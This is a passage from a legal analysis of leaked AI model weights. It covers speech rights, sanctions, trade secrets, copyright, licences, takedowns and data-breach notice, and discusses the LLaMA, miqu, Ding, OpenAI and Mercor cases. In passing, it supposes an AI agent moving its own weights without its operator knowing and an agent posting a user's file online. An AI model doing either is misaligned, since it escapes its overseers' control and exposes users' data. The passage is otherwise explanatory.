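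*Junger* gives this view more support because its reasoning is broad. Weights are arguably an efficient way to convey information about a model. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but nobody thinks this makes padlocks speech. If an object were speech because it conveys information about itself, every object would be speech.

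The comparison with source code is strongest in research. The *Bernstein* panel valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the method. AI researchers similarly share weights so that others can check their results. Weights might also count as scientific data, which few people can read in raw form. Rozenshtein concedes some of this but replies that people mainly use weights to run models. That seems right for most downloads but less convincing for a small model that a university releases with a paper. A court could protect that release without recognising a general right to distribute weights.

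Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct and not speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights those algorithms produce. If they are right, the government could restrict the hypothetical 2 TB file of weights more easily than a ten-page paper explaining how to train the model. To suppress the paper, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

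Another Lawfare essay makes the boldest claim on the other side, arguing that language models deserve the strongest constitutional protection because they are models of expressive activity, built out of speech. The essay calls this contestable. A statistical model of speech is not obviously speech itself.

### The rights of users and readers

A better argument is that people use weights to produce speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. If so, a ban on weights would restrict speech indirectly, much as a ban on printing presses would.

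Others doubt the premise. Alexander Tsesis, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), thinks it matters that machine-made text has no conscious speaker. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, accepts some protection but classes AI systems with loudspeakers, as tools that help people speak or listen. The government has more room to regulate such tools than speech itself.

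Rozenshtein agrees that users might have their own rights, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But he noted in 2024 that most people use AI through a company's servers and never need the weights. This reply is somewhat weaker now that open-weight models are "surging in popularity" (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

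The argument from editorial choice counts against publishing leaked weights, because the developer chose to keep them private. Someone who posts them would have to rely instead on the public's right to receive information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call about a union dispute. That ruling depended on the host having played no part in the interception and on the call being a matter of public concern. It would not protect the hypothetical contractor, who copied the weights. A stranger who reposts them could invoke the ruling but would struggle to show that a list of numbers informs public debate in the way that a leaked memo about the model's dangers plainly would.

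### Licensing with safeguards

Even if courts treat weights as speech, a narrow rule might survive. The *Lawfare* essay on AI safety laws examined SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have stopped developers from openly releasing some very large models unless they could reasonably rule out catastrophic uses. Its authors disagreed about the policy but thought the bill constitutional because it targeted what models do rather than any message. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect courts to strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

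The government's case would be stronger before a dangerous model's first release, when it can argue that a restriction will prevent real harm. After thousands of people have copied the file, the government would have difficulty showing that the rule reduces the harm directly and materially, as *Junger* requires. Evidence that rival models can do the same things, such as Anthropic's tests of weaker models in June 2026, would weaken its case further.

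Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech and concludes that any licensing regime should contain First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, since such a regime would survive a later ruling that weights are speech. The three *Freedman* safeguards are the obvious protections to start with. An is-informed letter like the one to Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with them because the agency imposes the restriction first and leaves the company to sue.

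The security objection is that courts are slow and officials may be unable to reveal classified evidence about a threat. But an applicant waiting for an export licence has not yet released the file, so a delay of some weeks does the government little harm.

The extent of the government's power to regulate open models is disputed. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) advised the government that it might have to tailor any measures on these models to the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government few ways to regulate them.

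Khawam's argument about chokepoints bears on when the government should act. Before publication, the clearest point is the developer's own decision to publish, because one company still holds the file. After publication, the government can still restrict the chips needed to run a large model, although the threshold in the November 2026 rule is too high to stop anyone from running the invented model.

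### The sanctions exemption for informational materials

A separate exemption limits sanctions. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreign countries and persons during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment to stop presidents from using this power against the exchange of ideas. As widened in 1994, it bars the President from regulating trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly and in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

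No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify for the exemption. Its list of examples is open-ended and covers digital media, which supports including them. Two federal judges also read the exemption broadly in 2020, when they blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because these would indirectly regulate the videos users exchanged. Those concerned about security reply that Congress meant to protect films and news, and that a model able to write working cyberattacks is closer to equipment. Weights do not carry a fixed message to an audience as a film does.

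The exemption also has limits that matter for a leak. It excludes exports that the government controls on certain national-security, non-proliferation and anti-terrorism grounds. OFAC applies it only to material that already exists in full, so it would not cover training a new model for a sanctioned customer. OFAC's Iran rules also do not exempt exports of software subject to the EAR.

The EAR's exclusion for published material therefore matters here too. Openly published weights are outside the EAR, so OFAC's restriction on software would not apply to them and the argument for the exemption would be strongest. The argument is much weaker for the contractor's secret transfer because the file was unpublished at the time. Whether the later posting, made without the developer's consent, counts as publication is a separate question.

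The exemption does not limit BIS, whose main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act, not IEEPA. It also protects imports, which could matter for foreign models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes a push in July to stop Americans from using Chinese AI models. If the President tried to do that under IEEPA, people who download the weights could invoke the Berman Amendment and cite the Supreme Court's 1965 decision upholding Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda.

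## The view that weights are the developer's property

A developer whose model has leaked claims to own the weights because it paid for the training. The Leaflet describes weights as the largest single investment in building a model. A rival that could lawfully use any copy it obtained would avoid that cost and could undercut the developer, which would then have less reason to train another model or to share one with outside researchers. Ownership also lets the developer decide who may run the model and with which safeguards.

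The law doesn't treat stolen weights like stolen physical property, though. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, and neither American nor EU law gives anyone a general right to own information. The developer must therefore rely on narrower rights. Trade-secret law suits a closed model best, but its protection can end once the weights are public. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and copyright, which would bind everyone, may not cover weights.

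### What makes a file a trade secret

American developers can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) and similar state laws. In the EU, Directive 2016/943 sets minimum rules that member states have put into national law. In both jurisdictions, the developer must prove that the weights meet the definition of a trade secret, which means that they were secret, that they had value and that the developer took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

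Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), information can be a trade secret only if people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. Closed weights meet this standard because no one can look them up, and ordinary questions to the model would not reveal all trillion numbers. A developer can also give the file to cloud hosts and customers without losing protection, provided they agree to keep it confidential.

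A developer can easily show that a leading model's weights have value, because customers pay for access that nobody else can sell them. This is harder with an old model. If anyone can download a better one for free, a rival gains little from the old model's weights, even if the developer has kept them perfectly secret.

Defendants have more grounds to dispute whether the developer took the required reasonable steps. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, lists the measures prosecutors relied on. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers. It logged file transfers, required two-factor authentication, and limited sensitive files to employees whose work concerned them. Software compared where employees badged in with where they logged on. Google also restricted network access for staff travelling to China, North Korea or Iran,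 and every employee signed a confidentiality agreement.

Ding evaded some of these security measures by having a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China. A jury still convicted him of stealing trade secrets, so security can be reasonable without being perfect. A developer that left its weights on an open server would have a much weaker claim. A developer might also have a much weaker claim if it let hundreds of engineers copy the whole file when an interface for running the model would have been enough.

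### How a later holder becomes liable

The DTSA gives a remedy against anyone who acquires a secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. An insider who copies weights with a valid login can therefore be liable. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival that trains an equally good model from scratch is not liable to the developer. The EU directive is slightly stricter about direct copying, because copying a confidential file without authority is unlawful even if the copier did not know it was a secret.

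Later recipients are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that someone before them had wrongfully obtained or disclosed the secret. The developer can inform them by letter, and anyone who keeps using the weights after receiving it can no longer claim not to have known.

The DTSA has a separate rule for accidents. A person who learns that a file is a trade secret and reached them by mistake is liable if they then use or disclose it, unless they had already materially changed their position, for instance by building a product on it. This rule could help a developer when an AI agent has moved its weights. Nobody can sue the agent, and the company running it may not have known what the agent was doing, but a human recipient may well realise that the file was not meant to be shared.

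A US judge can order a defendant to stop using the secret and take steps to protect it, and can issue a temporary order within days. In extraordinary circumstances the judge may have officers seize a device without warning its owner. The developer can also recover its losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court may add up to twice that sum. Courts in the EU can order similar measures, including destruction of the files, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

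The DTSA covers conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the misappropriation. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeal court, relied on this in 2024 when it let Motorola recover for a Chinese competitor's sales around the world. Enforcement abroad is difficult because American officers can't seize a foreign server and its operator may ignore an American order. The developer would also need a court in the server's country to act.

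### When posting ends the secret

Posting a file publicly can end its trade-secret protection even if the poster had no right to share it. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal judge in Virginia found that Scientology documents that had been on the internet for ten days were no longer secret. The judge thought the original poster might be liable, but that someone who merely downloaded the documents would not be.

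A California appeal court took a more careful view in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), which concerned a program for unlocking DVDs. The court said that posting a secret does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure, short-lived or otherwise limited. The program had spread too quickly to an eager audience for this exception to apply, so the court reversed a preliminary order against a man who had reposted it.

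The California approach is better for large weight files, because a file like the hypothetical 2 TB model takes hours to download. If the host removes the file within an hour and its logs show no complete downloads, the developer has a good argument that the weights are still secret. But if the uploader used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, there may be no central log or host to ask.

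Under the EU directive, a defendant can ask the court to lift an order once the information is no longer secret, but only if the defendant did not directly or indirectly cause the loss of secrecy. This ground is therefore available to someone who later downloaded leaked weights but not to the person who uploaded them.

### What the prosecuted engineers took

Theft of a trade secret can also be a federal crime. The two best-known prosecutions of engineers at American AI companies are those of Ding, who worked at Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked at OpenAI. Neither man is charged with stealing weights.

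Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. To avoid immediate detection, he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. During this period a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. When Google noticed some further uploads in December 2023, Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. Developers often ask for such statements after a leak, but Google could not rely on this one.

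In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced a wider case in February 2025, with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

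In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did find "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The timing of the evidence probably mattered. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, but the main documents that the indictment cites for intent to benefit the government, including an application to a Shanghai talent programme, date from that November and December. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal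 After IP Theft Trial*.

The seven theft convictions stood, each with a maximum of ten years. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

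The indictment sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories:

- the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs
- the design and performance of TPU machines and systems
- the software that manages TPUs
- the design of machines built around bought-in graphics chips (GPUs)
- the software that coordinates those GPUs
- a component of Google's custom network card
- the software for that card

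All of this material is for building and running a supercomputer that trains models, and none of it is a trained model. The Department of Justice alleged that Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the AI models themselves, but it did not charge him with stealing weights. His method of pasting material into notes probably would not have worked for weights, which can take up terabytes.

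The OpenAI case began on 30 September 2026, when staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and product plans. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

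Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with trade-secret theft. The charge carries up to five years in prison and is easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors don't have to show that anything said in the room was valuable or secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial, also before Chhabria, will start on 20 January 2027.

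OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Of these, only the upload could have included a weight file, and the charge concerns only the recording device. Judge Chhabria granted bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

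To convict someone of ordinary trade-secret theft, the government must prove that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The first requirement was not a problem in Ding's prosecution, because he wanted to build a company. But a person who posts weights free of charge because they think models should be open could say that they sought no one's economic benefit. Prosecutors would reply that every business that downloads the file benefits.

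The main federal hacking statute may not cover a leak by someone who was allowed to open the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not violate the statute merely by misusing files that their login allowed them to open.

### Why copyright in weights is doubtful

Copyright lasts for decades and survives publication, whereas trade-secret protection can end suddenly. Copyright would also bind people who never agreed to any terms. However, it is doubtful whether weights have an author, as copyright requires.

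In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court denied copyright to a plain telephone directory. It held that a work needs at least some creativity to be protected, however much effort and expense went into it, so the cost of a training run doesn't help the developer's claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeal court confirmed that a work also needs a human author. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets each of the trillion values in the invented model.

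Developers can answer that their engineers choose the training data, design the network and adjust the process until they like the result. Photographers don't place each speck of colour on a print either, and photographs have had copyright since the nineteenth century. This argument is serious but would probably fail. A photographer composes an image for people to look at, while engineers choose settings to make a model perform well, and copyright does not protect functional methods. Weights also fit poorly into the statutory definition of a computer program as a set of "statements or instructions", because they seem more like the data that those instructions process.

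European law is no clearer. The Leaflet cites the EU Court of Justice's 2012 decision in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which held that copyright does not protect what a program does, its programming language or the format of its data files. But World Programming had built a rival program that behaved like SAS's, so the ruling helps a company that imitates a model more than one that copies the file. The EU also gives database makers a special right, but in 2004 the court limited it to investment in collecting existing data. That may exclude weights, because training creates them. British law is more generous to developers in principle because it can treat the person who arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author, though the government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

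No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. (Whether weights contain copies of other people's works is a separate question.) The developer's copyright claim is stronger for the code, manuals and documentation that come with a model, because people write them.

### What a use licence can do

Developers respond to this uncertainty with contracts. A use licence can forbid a customer from copying the weights, passing them on, using them commercially or training another model on their output. A court can enforce these terms even if the weights have no copyright. If a customer breaks the terms, the developer can claim damages and ask the court to order the customer to stop.

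Someone who later finds the leaked file has not agreed to the developer's licence, even if a copy is in the same folder. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms against users who had downloaded free software without having to see or accept them. The result might differ if the leaked copy displayed the terms and required a click to accept them, but whoever leaks a model has little reason to keep that step.

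Copyright would close this gap. Copying a copyrighted work without permission is unlawful, so even someone who never read the licence must comply with its conditions or stop copying. Many open-weight licences follow this model, which open-source developers devised for human-written code. If weights have no copyright, much of such a licence works only as a contract, and its restrictions may not bind a third or fourth user of the file.

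The developer still has some claims against outsiders who were involved in the breach. Someone who persuades a customer to hand over the weights can be liable for inducing a breach of contract. Someone who receives the weights knowing that the customer had promised secrecy can be liable under trade-secret law. The developer may have only a doubtful copyright claim against a person who downloads the weights from a public link months later.

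### LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Most of the people who used the link had not agreed to Meta's terms.

Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, but kept giving the models to approved researchers and publicly defended its approach. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone. A trade-secret claim would have had weaknesses, since Meta had chosen to share the weights with a wide group and two US senators soon criticised how little it had done to contain them.

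The copies stayed in circulation. Within weeks programmers had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops, and other groups were building on it. One academic team tried to respect Meta's licence when it released Vicuna, a popular derivative. It published only the numerical differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original elsewhere. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. This gave businesses a lawful alternative and made the leaked version much less attractive.

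The second leak occurred in January 2024, when an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French company Mistral offered only through its own service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file to the customer that received it.

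Mensch commented on the model's page, suggesting that the poster consider giving credit, but did not demand the model's removal. The files remained available, and other users converted them into new formats and merged them with other models.

Mistral might have struggled in court if it had sued. Mensch described the model as one that the company had "distributed quite openly", and a defendant would quote this against any claim that the model was a closely guarded secret. He also said that Mistral had trained it starting from Llama 2, so part of the file's value came from Meta. Meta's licence let Mistral own its modifications but required anyone who distributed them to pass on Meta's terms. Two companies might therefore claim rights in the file that a downloader of miqu had. The downloader had probably signed nothing with Mistral.

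Meta and Mistral both had commercial reasons to tolerate the leaks. Meta wanted researchers to use its models, and Mistral had newer ones to sell. A developer whose best closed model leaked would have far more to lose, so these cases are better evidence of how copies spread than of how hard an owner would fight a leak.

### Takedown notices

The developer's quickest remedy is usually to send a takedown notice to the website hosting the weights. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that stores users' files avoids damages for their copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions, including removing material promptly after a valid notice. The developer can send the notice without first going to court. It identifies the work and its location and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. Most sites comply because keeping the file exposes them to a lawsuit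 for little benefit. In March 2023, for example, GitHub removed a project called llama-dl after a notice from Meta, although the project contained a script for downloading the weights and not the weights themselves.

The notice's weakness is that it depends on copyright. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the site must restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. For an American work, the developer generally can't sue until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Office registers only works by human authors, so it might refuse a file of weights. A court could then decide that weights have no copyright, which would deprive every developer of the remedy. A developer may prefer to leave one copy online rather than risk that ruling. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing may also have to pay damages, though a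 developer that sincerely believes in its copyright faces little risk of this while the question is unsettled.

A takedown notice is safer when the upload includes material that is clearly protected by copyright, such as the developer's own code or documentation. But the uploader can delete that material and post the weights again on their own.

American law has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual-property law. Congress specified that the DTSA does not count as intellectual-property law for this purpose, and in 2018 a federal court in Massachusetts relied on that to dismiss a trade-secret claim against the employer-review site Glassdoor. Hosts may still remove leaked weights under their own rules.

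The EU's Digital Services Act suits a leak better. It requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content, which covers breaches of EU and national law in general. A developer can therefore report leaked weights as an unlawfully disclosed trade secret without claiming copyright. A host that learns of illegal content this way and does nothing can lose its protection from liability.

Neither system removes copies that people have already saved, and people using BitTorrent can keep sharing the file even after the web page that lists the link is taken down. Notices are therefore most useful in the first hours, when they may preserve the weights' secrecy, and afterwards for keeping the leaked model off large commercial sites.

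### People who build on a leak in good faith

Suppose a small company downloads a model from a hosting site, spends $200,000 fine-tuning it to read medical invoices and sells the result to clinics. It later learns that the original model had leaked. The uploader had attached a permissive open-source licence, but the licence gave the company no permission because the uploader had no rights to grant. The licence still helps to show that the company had no reason to suspect a leak.

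Under trade-secret law, the company is not liable for what it did before it learned the truth, for example from the developer's letter. If the weights are still secret at that point, continued use can be unlawful. If thousands of people have already downloaded them, they are probably no longer secret.

In exceptional circumstances, the DTSA also lets a judge allow continued use in return for a reasonable royalty. Under the EU directive, someone who neither knew nor should have known of the misappropriation when they began using the secret can ask to pay compensation instead of stopping, if an order to stop would cause them disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. Good faith would matter less in copyright, since an innocent copier still infringes. If weights turned out to be protected by copyright, the company would need the developer's permission to go on copying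 and selling them.

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves in place most of the ability the developer paid to create. A company might offer to publish only its changes, as the Vicuna team did, but its customers would still need a lawful copy of the original weights.

The clinics are in a better position if they only send invoices to the company's server. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeal court held that Intel had not used a software company's secret source code merely by running a program that a third party had built with it. The judges compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. A clinic that receives answers from a leaked model is in a similar position. The company that holds the weights is closer to the baker, although it might argue that it has never known the numbers in any meaningful sense either. The clinics may be able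 to claim their money back from the company if the developer shuts it down.

### The contractor, the uploader and the downloader

The contractor in the invented case is the easiest person to sue. If the contractor signed the usual confidentiality agreement, copying the 2 TB file to a foreign server breached that agreement and was misappropriation under the DTSA, which applies because the copying began in California. The DTSA protects employees and contractors who disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't protect those who store the weights on their own server. The developer should seek a court order before the weights are posted, when it would help most. Damages are unlikely to make up for acting too late. The $190,000 that Ding must pay would cover a tiny part of the cost of a large training run, and few contractors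 could pay more.

The first uploader may be the contractor, an accomplice or someone who found the server. An accomplice who knew where the file came from is liable for disclosing it, since it was secret until it was posted. Someone who found the server by chance has a better defence, but not a strong one, because liability depends on what they had reason to know. A file that size, stored beside 200,000 attack transcripts, would make most people suspect that it belonged to an AI company. If the uploader is anonymous, the developer can ask a court to order the host to identify them. A DMCA subpoena would be quicker, but it requires a claim of copyright.

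The later downloader's position depends on the date and on what they knew. Someone who reads about the leak and takes a copy within the first hour may be acquiring a trade secret that is still protected, knowing it was stolen. If they download it a month later, after thousands of others, they have probably not misappropriated anything under *Lerma* or *Bunner*. They have signed no contract with the developer, and the copyright claim is untested. A rival company that runs the file commercially would still take a risk, because it has enough money to be worth suing and the developer would have good reason to make it the test case.

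## The view that a leak is a loss of other people's data

A data protection lawyer would ask a developer whose model has leaked to think first about the outsiders whose information leaked in the same breach, though the developer will probably start with its own investment.

The main reason for this view is that the people and organisations affected can act only if the developer tells them about the leak. A hospital can then warn a patient whose details were in a leaked prompt, and a programmer can change a password that was in an incident log. They had no say in how well the developer guarded the material, and the developer may be the only party that knows what leaked.

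Developers have some good reasons to delay notice. Early notices are often wrong, and an announcement can prompt other people to look for the file. In the invented example, the developer may also want to keep quiet while it seeks a court order in the ten days before the contractor's files become public. European law partly addresses these concerns by requiring notice in stages. The developer notifies the regulator first, usually in confidence, and notifies individuals directly only if the danger to them is serious.

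### Who owes notice under the GDPR

The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, so a Californian developer with European customers normally has to comply. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidents and does not require proof that a stranger read the data. Regulators treat an email to the wrong address as a breach. An AI agent that posts a user's file online has almost certainly caused one too, even though no outsider broke in.

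A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. When a bank's employees use a model through a business account, the bank is usually the controller and the developer its processor. When people use the developer's consumer chatbot, the developer is normally the controller of their data.

A defensive data set can change these roles. If the developer copies the bank's suspicious prompts into an archive to improve its own filters, it has chosen a new purpose for them and probably becomes the controller of that copy. It would then have to notify the regulator and individuals itself, rather than leave this to the bank.

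### The 72-hour deadline and the risk test

Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay". This duty has no exception for minor breaches, because the controller, not the processor, must judge the risk.

The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify its data protection authority. It can skip this notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. According to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, the 72 hours start when the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The controller can carry out a short investigation first. Weekends count, so a controller that becomes certain at 9 a.m. on a Thursday has until 9 a.m. on Sunday.

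The notice describes the breach, its likely consequences and the response, with rough numbers of people and records. The controller can send these details in stages, and may have to if the archive is large. If 50 people split the hypothetical archive of 200,000 transcripts and spent two minutes on each, they would need almost 17 eight-hour days. Software can do a first pass much faster, but someone still has to decide whether an unnamed patient is identifiable.

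The risk depends on who has the data and on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A leaked request for a pasta recipe poses little danger even with the user's name attached, but a question about HIV treatment could lead to someone losing their job. If the archive was encrypted, the key is safe and the developer has a backup, the developer may not need to notify anyone, though it must still record the breach internally.

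If the risk to individuals is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too, in plain language and without undue delay. There are three exceptions:

- encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable to whoever took it
- the controller has since acted so that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise
- contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, in which case the controller must make a public announcement or do something equally effective

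The authority can overrule a controller that decides not to tell people. Failing to give a required notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer with its main EU office in Dublin would normally notify only the Irish authority, but a developer with no office in the EU must notify the authority in each member state where affected people live. The UK has kept the 72-hour rule in its own version of the GDPR. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify the authorities and individuals immediately, but lets a company not notify individuals if it has effectively prevented harm.

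### What the digital omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed relaxing these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to create a high risk, the test that now applies to notifying individuals.

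Neither change is in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced only that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) says the Council's version would also lengthen deadlines and review which breaches companies must report, but stresses that no obligation has changed yet. In December 2026 a controller must therefore still report, within 72 hours, any breach that is likely to create a risk, even if the risk isn't high.

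The higher threshold would spare authorities many trivial reports. But a developer that wrongly judged a leak of prompts to be moderate could keep it from the only body able to correct the mistake. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so the omnibus would not settle whether weights count as personal data.

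### Why American laws reach logs more easily than weights

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has its own breach law, and most list the types of data that trigger a notice. California's list includes a person's name together with a Social Security number, driving licence number, medical information or certain biometric data. An email address with its password also counts.

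A file of model weights is very unlikely to match such a list. It does not list names beside Social Security numbers, so a developer that wanted to send letters would not know whom to address. Even if someone extracted a real person's number from the model, the developer would have to show only that this person was at risk, which would hardly justify writing to everyone whose words were in the training data.

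Logs and transcripts are different because people paste almost anything into a prompt. A nurse's question may include a patient's name and medication, and an incident log may contain an employee's email address and password. California's list covers both combinations, but it doesn't cover a user's account of an affair. A leak of that conversation might therefore require no notice in California, although it could easily pose a high risk under the GDPR.

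Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents of a data breach within 30 days of discovering it, with extra time if the police need it or to establish the scope of the breach. If more than 500 residents must be notified, the company must also send a copy of the notice to the state attorney general within 15 days of telling them. A company that holds the data for another business must tell that business immediately. California residents can also sue over the theft of some types of unencrypted data if poor security caused it, and can claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss, or $1 million to $8 million in total for 10,000 people.

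### What Mercor told its experts and customers

Mercor recruits specialists to help AI companies train their models. In March 2026 someone put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and the malware stole login credentials. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the letter it sent to the specialists, says that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

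Mercor publicly confirmed the breach at the start of April, and Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the breach might have exposed sensitive company and user data. Early that month, Mercor also emailed experts that it was investigating an incident. On 25 and 26 June, at least 87 days after the intruder's last day of access, it sent letters telling individuals which of their data had been taken. The letters offered two years of free credit monitoring, and Mercor attributed the delay to a careful review of the files.

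Mercor said in an update on 25 June that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information, and that no employee data was affected. It said it had been in regular contact with customers throughout and had given each of them its own findings. It also said the impact on customers was small because many work on their own platforms.

The people suing Mercor describe a much larger theft. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, summarises a complaint that cites press reports of 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It also mentions 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These are allegations, and they do not necessarily contradict Mercor's account, because video files are large and 3 terabytes could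 concern a small share of five million people.

Every state's breach-notification law covers a name combined with a Social Security number, so that part of the loss plainly required notices. The source code was not personal data, and any duty to tell customers about it would come mainly from contracts. The commercial effect is less clear. Mercor said that all "frontier labs" had increased their work with it, but the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) says that it lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or Meta had already returned.

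### The 53 images from ChatGPT

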